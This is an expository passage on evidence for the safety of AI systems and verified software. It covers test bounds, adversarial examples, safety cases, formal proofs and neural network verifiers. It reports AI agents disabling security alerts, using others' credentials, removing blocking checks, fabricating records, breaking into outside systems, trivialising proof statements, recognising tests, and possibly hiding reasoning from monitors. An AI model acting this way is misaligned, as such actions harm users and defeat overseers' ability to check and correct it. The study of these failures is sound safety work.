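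Success on short tasks gives weaker assurance about long ones. Suppose a language model working as an agent completes 3,000 test tasks of ten steps each without a failure. If all steps are alike, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000 steps, so a task of 1,000 steps could still fail nearly 10 per cent of the time. But the steps may not be alike, because an agent that has met obstacles for hours faces situations that no ten-step test contains.

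OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and says that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. That is encouraging, but the tests cover kinds of failure that people had already noticed. Some failures would be hard to think of in advance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes another case, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to cover a monitoring system's notifications too, and disabled security alerts.

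The system may also change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many organisations build on language models that another company maintains and may update without telling them. A clean record from before such an update is a record of a different system.

### Adversarial examples

The failure rate in ordinary cases is no longer the relevant number when someone is searching for failures. Learned systems are especially vulnerable to such searches because of *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy imperceptibly changed a photograph of a panda, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

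Attackers find these inputs by adapting the calculation used to train networks. They keep the network's numbers fixed, work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, and shift the pixels to increase the error. The list of these effects is called the *gradient*.

Random tests are very unlikely to find such inputs. Consider a network that adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. If a tester shifts every pixel up or down at random by the same tiny amount, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by about 390 times the effect of one pixel, which is the square root of 150,000. If an attacker instead chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight, all 150,000 effects add up, so the same shift per pixel changes the total almost 400 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers exploit the same accumulation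 of small effects.

Researchers proposed many defences and supported most of them with experiments in which known attacks failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, excluding those that came with a proof. They broke six completely and a seventh partly.

All seven defences had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. One way to hide it is to round the colours in a picture before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. Athalye and his colleagues kept the rounding when they ran the network, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Against defences that altered each picture at random, they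 averaged the gradient over many alterations.

The defences had withstood the attacks their designers tried, but those experiments could not establish the claim that they would withstand all attacks within a stated limit on the size of the change to the input. One of the two unbroken defences trained the network on adversarial examples, and Athalye and his colleagues could not push its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. This was respectable evidence, but it also came from a finite list of attacks, so other researchers developed certified defences, whose guarantees are proved.

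### Language models that recognise tests

A lift does not notice that an inspector is riding in it. A language model may work out from the wording of a task, or from files that look invented, that it is in a test, and then answer differently. Let s be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose it never misbehaves in those. If its failure rate is otherwise p, a tester sees failures at the rate (1 − s)p, and the rule of three gives

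p < 3/(n(1 − s)).

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 clean tests as tests, the upper limit they set on its failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, they set no limit on that rate.

Tests can also make a model look less careful than it is in real use. Some models do a great deal of *metagaming*, which means reasoning about what a test is checking for and adjusting to it. In *How we measure alignment*, which discusses tests of GPT-6.2, OpenAI reports that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, and its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is about. For example, a model might treat a warning in an artificial setting as part of a puzzle it is supposed to get past.

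Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. A guarantee requires the rate itself, and OpenAI published the direction of the gap between tests and real use but not its size.

OpenAI has tried to make tests harder to recognise by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model continue them. When the task involves tools, another language model has to invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that it is a test. OpenAI expects realistic tests to become harder to make, because test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

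The company also gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. The auditors change the task, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Such a search can find failures too rare to turn up in a random sample, but it can't measure how often they occur in use, because the auditors don't sample their cases from ordinary tasks.

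### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company may test a language model on a thousand questions and then use it to answer billions. By the rule of three, a model that passes all thousand tests could still fail up to three million times in a billion. This bound is weak partly because it uses only whether each answer passed or failed, not how close the model came to failing.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a question produces the unwanted behaviour the question's *elicitation probability*. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, researchers can calculate this probability from the probabilities that the model gives to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

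Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst questions, so the method has to predict how bad these become as the number of questions grows. Let Q(n) be the level of elicitation probability reached by only one question in n. The method assumes that, for large n, −ln Q(n) is proportional to a negative power of n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose one question in 100 produces the behaviour with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, it will be 2.67 for one question in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 questions will produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts,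 although the worst in a test of 1,000 did so only about once in 10,000.

The assumption has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues give reasons for expecting the Gumbel pattern, from which the power law follows. They fit the power law to the ten highest values in the test set and extend the line.

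They tried this on several Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 questions for each substance. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000. In a safety forecast, the dangerous error is an underestimate. Their forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

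They also calculated the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every question once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even when each question is very unlikely to get a bad answer. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

A specific sentence is only a stand-in for dangerous help, since the same instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and checked whether each answer contained a telling keyword. They correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst question would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. They also tested whether the model would make choices such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off,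 using 100,000 sets of instructions that gave it different jobs and personalities. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in open-ended work.

The forecasts are much more informative than the rule of three, but they are not guarantees, because they put no stated limit on the chance of error. The extreme value theorem describes a pattern that emerges as samples grow without limit, and it can't establish whether a test of 1,000 questions is large enough for that pattern to hold. Across all the misuse settings, forecasts of the worst question missed by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have missed by far more. Jones and colleagues checked deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a billion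 questions is a million times the size of a thousand-question test.

They also keep two of the conditions as assumptions: test questions and later questions come from the same distribution, and the people asking do not adapt their questions to the model's answers. An attacker who adapts is not drawing from that distribution. The remaining condition could fail if a model recognised the test questions and had lower elicitation probabilities on those questions, so that the line started in the wrong place.

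### Safety cases

Someone has to decide whether all this evidence is enough. In aviation and nuclear power, companies present it in a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers of the most capable AI systems do the same, either voluntarily or for a regulator.

Lee and colleagues describe a common way to lay out such a document. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement, such as "the boiler never overheats". *Evidence* is a proof, a test result or a record of use. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones. In the boiler case, a proof supports the claim about the controller and test results support the claim about the valve. The layout lets a reader see at once if the claim about the sensor has no evidence.

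Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI, including formal methods, experiments, expert judgement and studies of a network's internal workings. In older industries, engineers designed a system to a precise specification and argued deductively from its parts. AI developers discover many of a system's abilities only after training it, and can often argue only that it is no worse than what it replaces. That argument requires that what it replaces was acceptable, which nobody may have checked. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It asks instead for a clear, checkable argument, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

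On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for the stage of training in which models learn from reward. Two months earlier, agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run of a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new kinds of behaviour emerge at each level of capability.

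The documentation would cover training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They would use models from the training runs to attack their own *sandboxes*, the closed environments where models run. They would store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training.

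The Chinese report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives more detail on how people would check the argument. A colleague would look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and the training team would have to reply. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time. The company would also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the argument. After a serious incident, it would investigate the causes and publish its findings.

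These rules give the argument some of the hostile readers De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would never have. They set no standard for how strong the evidence must be. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about relying on enumerated risks. A list covers only the failures its writers thought of, and for AI agents such lists have repeatedly proved incomplete.

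*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI was itself using safety cases by November. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. But the layers may fail together, like the separately written programs. A model capable enough to find an unknown way out of the sandbox may well do so in a way the monitor was not built to detect. A sandbox is mostly ordinary written software, so parts of it could be proved correct, and it would be a natural place to apply Littlewood and Rushby's formula.

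OpenAI has also let in outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the task of one of them, Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems. It is to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and has split the question into four claims:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
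- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Assessors could in principle settle the claim about internal use by reading the whole record, which is finite, provided they can recognise an attempt. The claim about detectable reasoning is harder to settle because it concerns attempts that nobody has yet seen, and a model that hides its reasoning from monitors might also hide it from the assessors.

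## Whether proved software behaves as proved

Hoare's followers expect a verified program to be free of the faults that its theorem excludes, while Fetzer and Smith expect it to fail wherever an assumption is false or the model leaves something out. Both can be right, and engineers have now used verified software long enough to show how many faults the proofs removed and where the rest were.

### CompCert and the random programs

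If a compiler translates a correct program incorrectly, the program can give wrong results, and rereading it won't reveal why. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote and verified CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years, spread over five years.

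CompCert's theorem guarantees that whenever CompCert translates a C program into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, everything the assembly code can do when it runs is something the C program allows. The theorem does not restrict what the assembly code does after the program has done something that the C language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero. It also doesn't guarantee that CompCert will accept any given program, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The proof starts after another component has analysed the program's text, and it ends before the assembler and linker turn the assembly code into a file that a computer can run.

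In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr compared CompCert with ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. Each program finishes by printing a number calculated from its variables. All correct compilers should produce code that prints the same number, so the researchers could look for bugs without knowing the right answer in advance. If the code from one compiler printed a different number from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug.

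"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years of testing. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly. The bugs included 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. At least 124 of these 281 were in the middle stage, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster.

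The tests found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which Leroy had verified. The wrong translations came from the front end, part of which was unverified at the time. Two other bugs came from the formal description of the hardware. In one case, a PowerPC instruction takes a 16-bit offset, which can go no lower than −32,768, but CompCert produced one with an offset of −44,432. The description had left out the limit on the assumption that the assembler would catch any offset outside it, which the assembler did. CompCert also crashed a few times, which its theorem allows. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler tested in which the tests could no longer find a wrong translation, after about six processor-years of testing.

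This is good evidence for the first view, because the same test found many faults in the unverified compilers in the stage where CompCert had none. But the test also found errors that the proof could not have ruled out.

### seL4, Spectre and Meltdown

An operating-system kernel controls which memory each program may use, so a bug in it can expose everything on the machine. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia described how they verified a small kernel called seL4 in Isabelle. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest mostly on reusable tools and methods.

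The theorem is that the C code does only what a much shorter and more abstract specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes or writes outside its assigned memory. While verifying the C code, Klein and his colleagues found 160 bugs, of which testing and other checks had found only 16. Most were slips such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

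They listed the parts they assumed were correct: the C compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware. In 2013 members of the team removed the compiler from this list for one type of processor by proving that the machine instructions match the C code.

Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* recounts how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited expert hackers to break into helicopter flight control software that engineers had built with formal methods. The hackers repeatedly tried and failed to take control. This result is encouraging, but like any test, it covers only the attacks they tried.

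In January 2018 researchers announced two attacks that no proof about seL4's code had ruled out. Modern processors save time by guessing. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if i is smaller than the length of the table, read entry i". The processor guesses that i is small enough and reads the entry before the comparison finishes. If the guess was wrong, it discards the result, so the program's variables are the same as if the read had never happened.

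But the read leaves a trace in the cache, a small fast memory. In the Spectre attack, an attacker chooses an i so large that "entry i" is a secret byte somewhere else in memory. The processor, still guessing, uses this byte to choose which of 256 other locations to load. It then discards its results, but the location it loaded stays in the cache and is now quicker to read than the other 255. The attacker times all 256 and so learns the byte. In the related Meltdown attack, an ordinary program reads the kernel's memory in a similar way on many Intel processors, which checked too late whether the program had permission.

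seL4's theorem remained true. Its description of the processor contains memory and registers but no guesses, and no instruction in it takes any time. Calling this a hardware fault, which the assumptions covered, is only partly right. In the Spectre attack, the processor calculated every value exactly as its manual required. The manual did not specify how long each step would take, and neither did the proof. seL4's developers had to add a separate defence against Meltdown on the affected processors.

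### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A *distributed system* runs on several computers that have to agree with one another even if messages get lost or some of the computers fail. Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in a 2017 study. They read the code, ran tests and found 16 bugs. All of these were in the trusted base:

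- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and its clients. In Verdi, this code could misread the text of an ordinary request, which let a client slip in an extra command.
- Three were in specifications. One was supposed to require that the system carry out each request exactly once, but a program that carried out requests twice also satisfied it.
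- Two were in the verification tools. An interruption at the wrong moment could make one tool approve an incorrect program.

They found no errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the three teams had set out to verify them. The remaining bugs could still crash servers or return wrong answers to clients.

Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and his colleagues built tests for this boundary that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. This supports combining proof with testing, since the proofs had left only a small part of each system that needed tests.

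### The Wi-Fi handshake

Sometimes the fault is in what people chose to prove. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that an attacker can't learn this key and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker could nevertheless decrypt some of the traffic. They called the attack KRACK, short for key reinstallation attack.

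When the third message arrives, the phone installs the key, which means it starts encrypting with it, and sends the fourth message. If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third, and the phone installs the same key again. Each installation resets the counter that numbers the phone's packets. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

The reset matters because the phone encrypts each packet with a string of bits, the *keystream*, that depends only on the key and the packet's number. The phone flips each bit of the packet where the keystream has a 1. If the keystream is 0101, the phone encrypts the packet 0110 as 0011. After a reset, it reuses the same keystream and encrypts 1010 as 1111. The two encrypted packets differ in their first two bits, and so do the originals, so anyone who knows one of the originals can work out the other without learning the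 key.

Both properties proved in 2005 hold throughout the attack. The proof covered agreement on a key but did not model when the phone installs the key or what happens to the counter. The Wi-Fi standard allowed a phone to reinstall the key, so even an implementation that followed the standard exactly was vulnerable. The fix is to ignore a request to install a key that is already in use. A proof could have ruled out the attack if the model had included that rule and the specification had required that no packet number be used twice with the same key, but nobody had thought to ask for such a proof.

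### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proving software correct took so much work that it was limited to a few small and important programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Smith puts the proofs at 180 million lines (*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

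The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by *fuzzing*, running it on huge numbers of random and altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, the code that passes the input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected outcome of these tests into a specification that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check in the code that stops the program if it fails). Claude wrote the proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

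RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) reports that a project uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which fuzzers had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. In another library, a counter could fall below zero during decompression, causing the program to write outside its memory. The project also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude repaired bugs itself and then proved the repaired versions correct.

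Anthropic acknowledged several limits to the guarantee. It covers only the chosen entry points, so the libraries may have other bugs. It also assumes that the program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and that the mathematical descriptions of Linux and a RISC-V processor are accurate. Most phones and laptops have other kinds of processor, so they run different machine code from the code in the proofs. If Claude repaired a library before proving it safe, the proof applies only to users who have the repaired version.

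"Exits normally" is a useful specification because it makes sense for any library, which let the project cover so many libraries without experts on each one. It is also weak, since a decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it.

### Signal's encryption library

Google DeepMind chose a much more demanding specification for a single library. In November 2026 it announced that it had used AI agents in a system called AlphaProof Code to verify parts of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Libnanews' *Signal* lists the properties: outsiders can't read the messages, each participant can be sure who the other is, and some protection remains after an attacker has stolen certain keys. Signal provides the last property by repeatedly changing its keys. A stolen key should not reveal earlier messages, and fresh exchanges between the two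 phones should eventually stop the attacker from reading new ones.

These properties are specific to Signal, so people had to help write them down. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers worked with several AI models to translate Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed each one. Agents then wrote the proofs in Lean. Other agents audited the result and selected about one per cent of the code for people to examine. The verification took four weeks, although UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that earlier formal work by the Signal Foundation made it faster.

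The researchers announced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides these into 1.2 million lines on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million on whether the machine instructions carry it out. DeepMind verified the compiled code for a common type of Arm processor, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base. The trusted base contains the specification and the description of the machine. It is about 26,000 lines long, or one line for every 250 lines of proof, which is short enough for experts to read.

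The proof treats the basic cryptographic operations as perfect. It assumes, for example, that nobody can work out a secret key from the matching public one. No mathematician has proved this for any practical system, including Rabin's. A large quantum computer could make one such assumption false. Libnanews notes that Signal's method of confirming identities still relies on an assumption of this kind, although its messages are meant to stay secret even from such a computer. DeepMind did not verify the rest of the app or the phone it runs on, and an attacker who keeps access to the phone can read messages before Signal encrypts them, so Tom's Hardware went too far in taking the result to mean that "Signal is safe".

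DeepMind found no new flaws in the parts it verified, but the specification might have been too weak to exclude any. To check this, the researchers put two old flaws that Signal had repaired back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the agents proved that the altered code violated the specification. This was a sensible experiment on the specification, but it tested only two flaws, both already known. It can't show whether the specification covers a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet, such as KRACK before it was discovered.

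### What becomes cheap and what does not

Proving software correct now takes far less time and money. Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026) reports that a university researcher and her colleagues used AI to verify Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, when a similar task had taken three specialists five months. Wang and colleagues translated the core of CompCert, which has grown to 149,000 lines of Rocq, into Lean in about six weeks. One expert directed the agents, and only three of his 1,071 interventions gave them technical advice.

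Tests of AI-written proofs show the same progress, but also limits on larger programs. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, that proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements in one established benchmark and all 189 in another. They then generated harder statements about real implementations, which covered details such as numbers too large for the space available. The system proved 1,054 of 2,000 with 30 minutes for each statement.

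*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write whole collections of connected code together with the proofs. The best agent fully succeeded on 27 of 43 collections, and no agent fully succeeded on ten of them. The agents tended to prove each statement separately, while the difficult cases needed intermediate results shared between proofs. Some agents made the task easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. That is legitimate, but if the complicated algorithm was there for speed and the specification doesn't cover speed, the proved software will be noticeably slower.

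Specifications have not become easier to produce to the same degree as proofs, and a kernel cannot detect a bad one. After the agents translated CompCert's theorems into Lean, an audit found that they had reduced 1,091 of the statements to "True". Since "True" is trivial to prove, Lean would have accepted the proofs, but those theorems would have established nothing about the new compiler. Ye and colleagues checked every specification in their benchmark by hand, yet they found some errors only when they had agents try to prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy.

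An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a specification contributes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude searched for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. When Claude attempted an informal proof that the code was correct, it found eight of the bugs if it had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 if the researchers told it the rule. The sample is small, and some Claude models could recall many of the older bugs from their training. Still, both trials used the same code and model, so the difference came from knowing the rule.

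AI can also write specifications, and the agents that worked on Signal helped write them. Klein and June Andronick, who worked on seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that this can create a false sense of security. An AI system that infers the specification from the code may copy a mistake into it, and the proof will then succeed despite the mistake. Someone who knows what the software is for still has to read the specification. Succinct, a company that verified its own cryptographic protocols with Claude, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs. The proofs also exposed a technical error in 30 pages of mathematics.

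Someone also has to check that the formal description matches the running code. Anthropic's FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. It consists of a paper, a protocol in Lean and a program, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that its makers do not guarantee that the three agree. Testing can still find defects that a proof has missed. Inc. Russia reports that the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects with its own tests.

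All these theorems are about compilers, kernels and libraries, whose behaviour follows from rules that people or AI systems wrote as code. None is about how Claude or Gemini, the networks that wrote many of the proofs, will behave. Nobody needs such a theorem to rely on the proofs, because once a proof assistant's kernel has checked a proof, nobody has to trust the network that wrote it.

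## What can be proved about a trained network

Programs called network verifiers can now prove some properties of trained networks. They work on networks far smaller than Claude or Gemini, and only for properties that people can state as inequalities between numbers.

### Checking a network piece by piece

Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist largely of *ReLU units* (rectified linear units). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which we write as ReLU(z). A unit is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds a constant. It is therefore *piecewise linear*, meaning that its graph consists of straight or flat pieces joined at the edges.

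Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x is positive, only the first unit is on and y = x. If x is negative, only the second is on and y = −x. To prove that y never exceeds 1, a verifier can check these two straight pieces separately. The highest value on each piece is at one end, so checking x = −1, 0 and 1, where y is 1, 0 and 1, proves the bound for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. When there are more inputs, the pieces are regions with flat sides, and a standard method called linear programming finds the highest value on each.

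The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. A network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, though many of them never occur. For x between 0 and 1, the function t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two pieces. If we feed its output into a second copy, the result rises and falls twice and has four pieces. Each further copy adds two units and doubles the number of pieces, so a chain of 20 copies has 40 units and more than a million pieces.

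A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a verifier with enough time can settle any question of this kind about it. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can do this for programs in general.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it. But a method that always found violations quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems, for which nobody has found a fast method in decades of trying.

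Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether statements can be made true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition has the form "a or b or c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise, and "not a" is 1 − a. The results for n conditions add up to n only if all of them hold, so a verifier that can determine whether the network's output ever reaches n can solve the puzzle. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

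This result is about the worst case, and practical networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends linear programming by temporarily allowing a unit's output not to match its input, then repairing the mismatch. It splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing that unit five times. Often it had to split only about a tenth of the units before it could work out the state of all the others.

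Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had trained the networks to replace a table of more than two gigabytes, and together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a bad input between the simulated ones.

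Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network's advice differed from the table's, confirming a discrepancy that engineers had seen in simulations.

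One of the failures shows how hard it is to state even a simple property correctly. The property, which seemed obvious, was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result. The violations were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification.

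The theorems also cover only the network's advice. Proving that aircraft following this advice stay apart would require combining the theorems with a model of how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left this for later work.

### Interval bounds and how to tighten them

A verifier can avoid checking every piece by calculating a range of possible values for each unit in turn, but the calculated range can be wider than the true one. For example, if y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1, the true output is always 0. But if we know only that each term lies between 0 and 1, y could be as low as 0 − 1 = −1 or as high as 1 − 0 = 1.

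The range from −1 to 1 is sound, since it contains every value the network can produce, but it is very loose. It proves that y is less than 2 but not that y is less than ½, which is also true. The range is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary separately, when both depend on the same x. In a deep network, the ranges usually get looser from layer to layer, because the calculation for each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

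We can tighten the range by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. This is called a *linear relaxation*. In the example, the unit is never off, so ReLU(x) is simply x, and the difference x − x is exactly 0. The method is more interesting if x can range from −1 to 1, where interval bounds again give −1 to 1. ReLU(x) is then never above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends, and never below the line x/2. Therefore

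y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½,

and by the same argument y ≥ −½. The range is half as wide because the two x's cancel. The lower line could have any slope between 0 and 1, but slopes of 0 and 1 would both give an upper bound of 1. The best verifiers therefore adjust the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound.

Splitting the problem removes the remaining error. If x is at least 0, both terms equal x and y is 0. If x is at most 0, both terms are 0 and so is y. This is the idea behind *branch and bound*. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they don't settle the question, it splits the problem in two, for example by assuming that a certain unit is on in one half and off in the other. It then bounds each half and splits again where necessary. Whenever the bounds settle one part, the verifier can skip all the pieces in it. With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, this method is both sound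 and complete for ReLU networks, though in the worst case it must check an exponential number of pieces.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gives results for 13 tools. The best ones used linear relaxations with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors.

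Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The aircraft networks are now a routine test, with a time limit of about two minutes for each property.

Most of the networks have between a few thousand and a few million adjustable numbers. The largest, an image classifier, has 138 million, but only 18 tasks involve it, and some of those allow just one pixel to change. Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify because it contains operations more complicated than ReLU. The competition's two transformers for classifying small pictures have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers. They classify only about 60 per cent of the pictures correctly.

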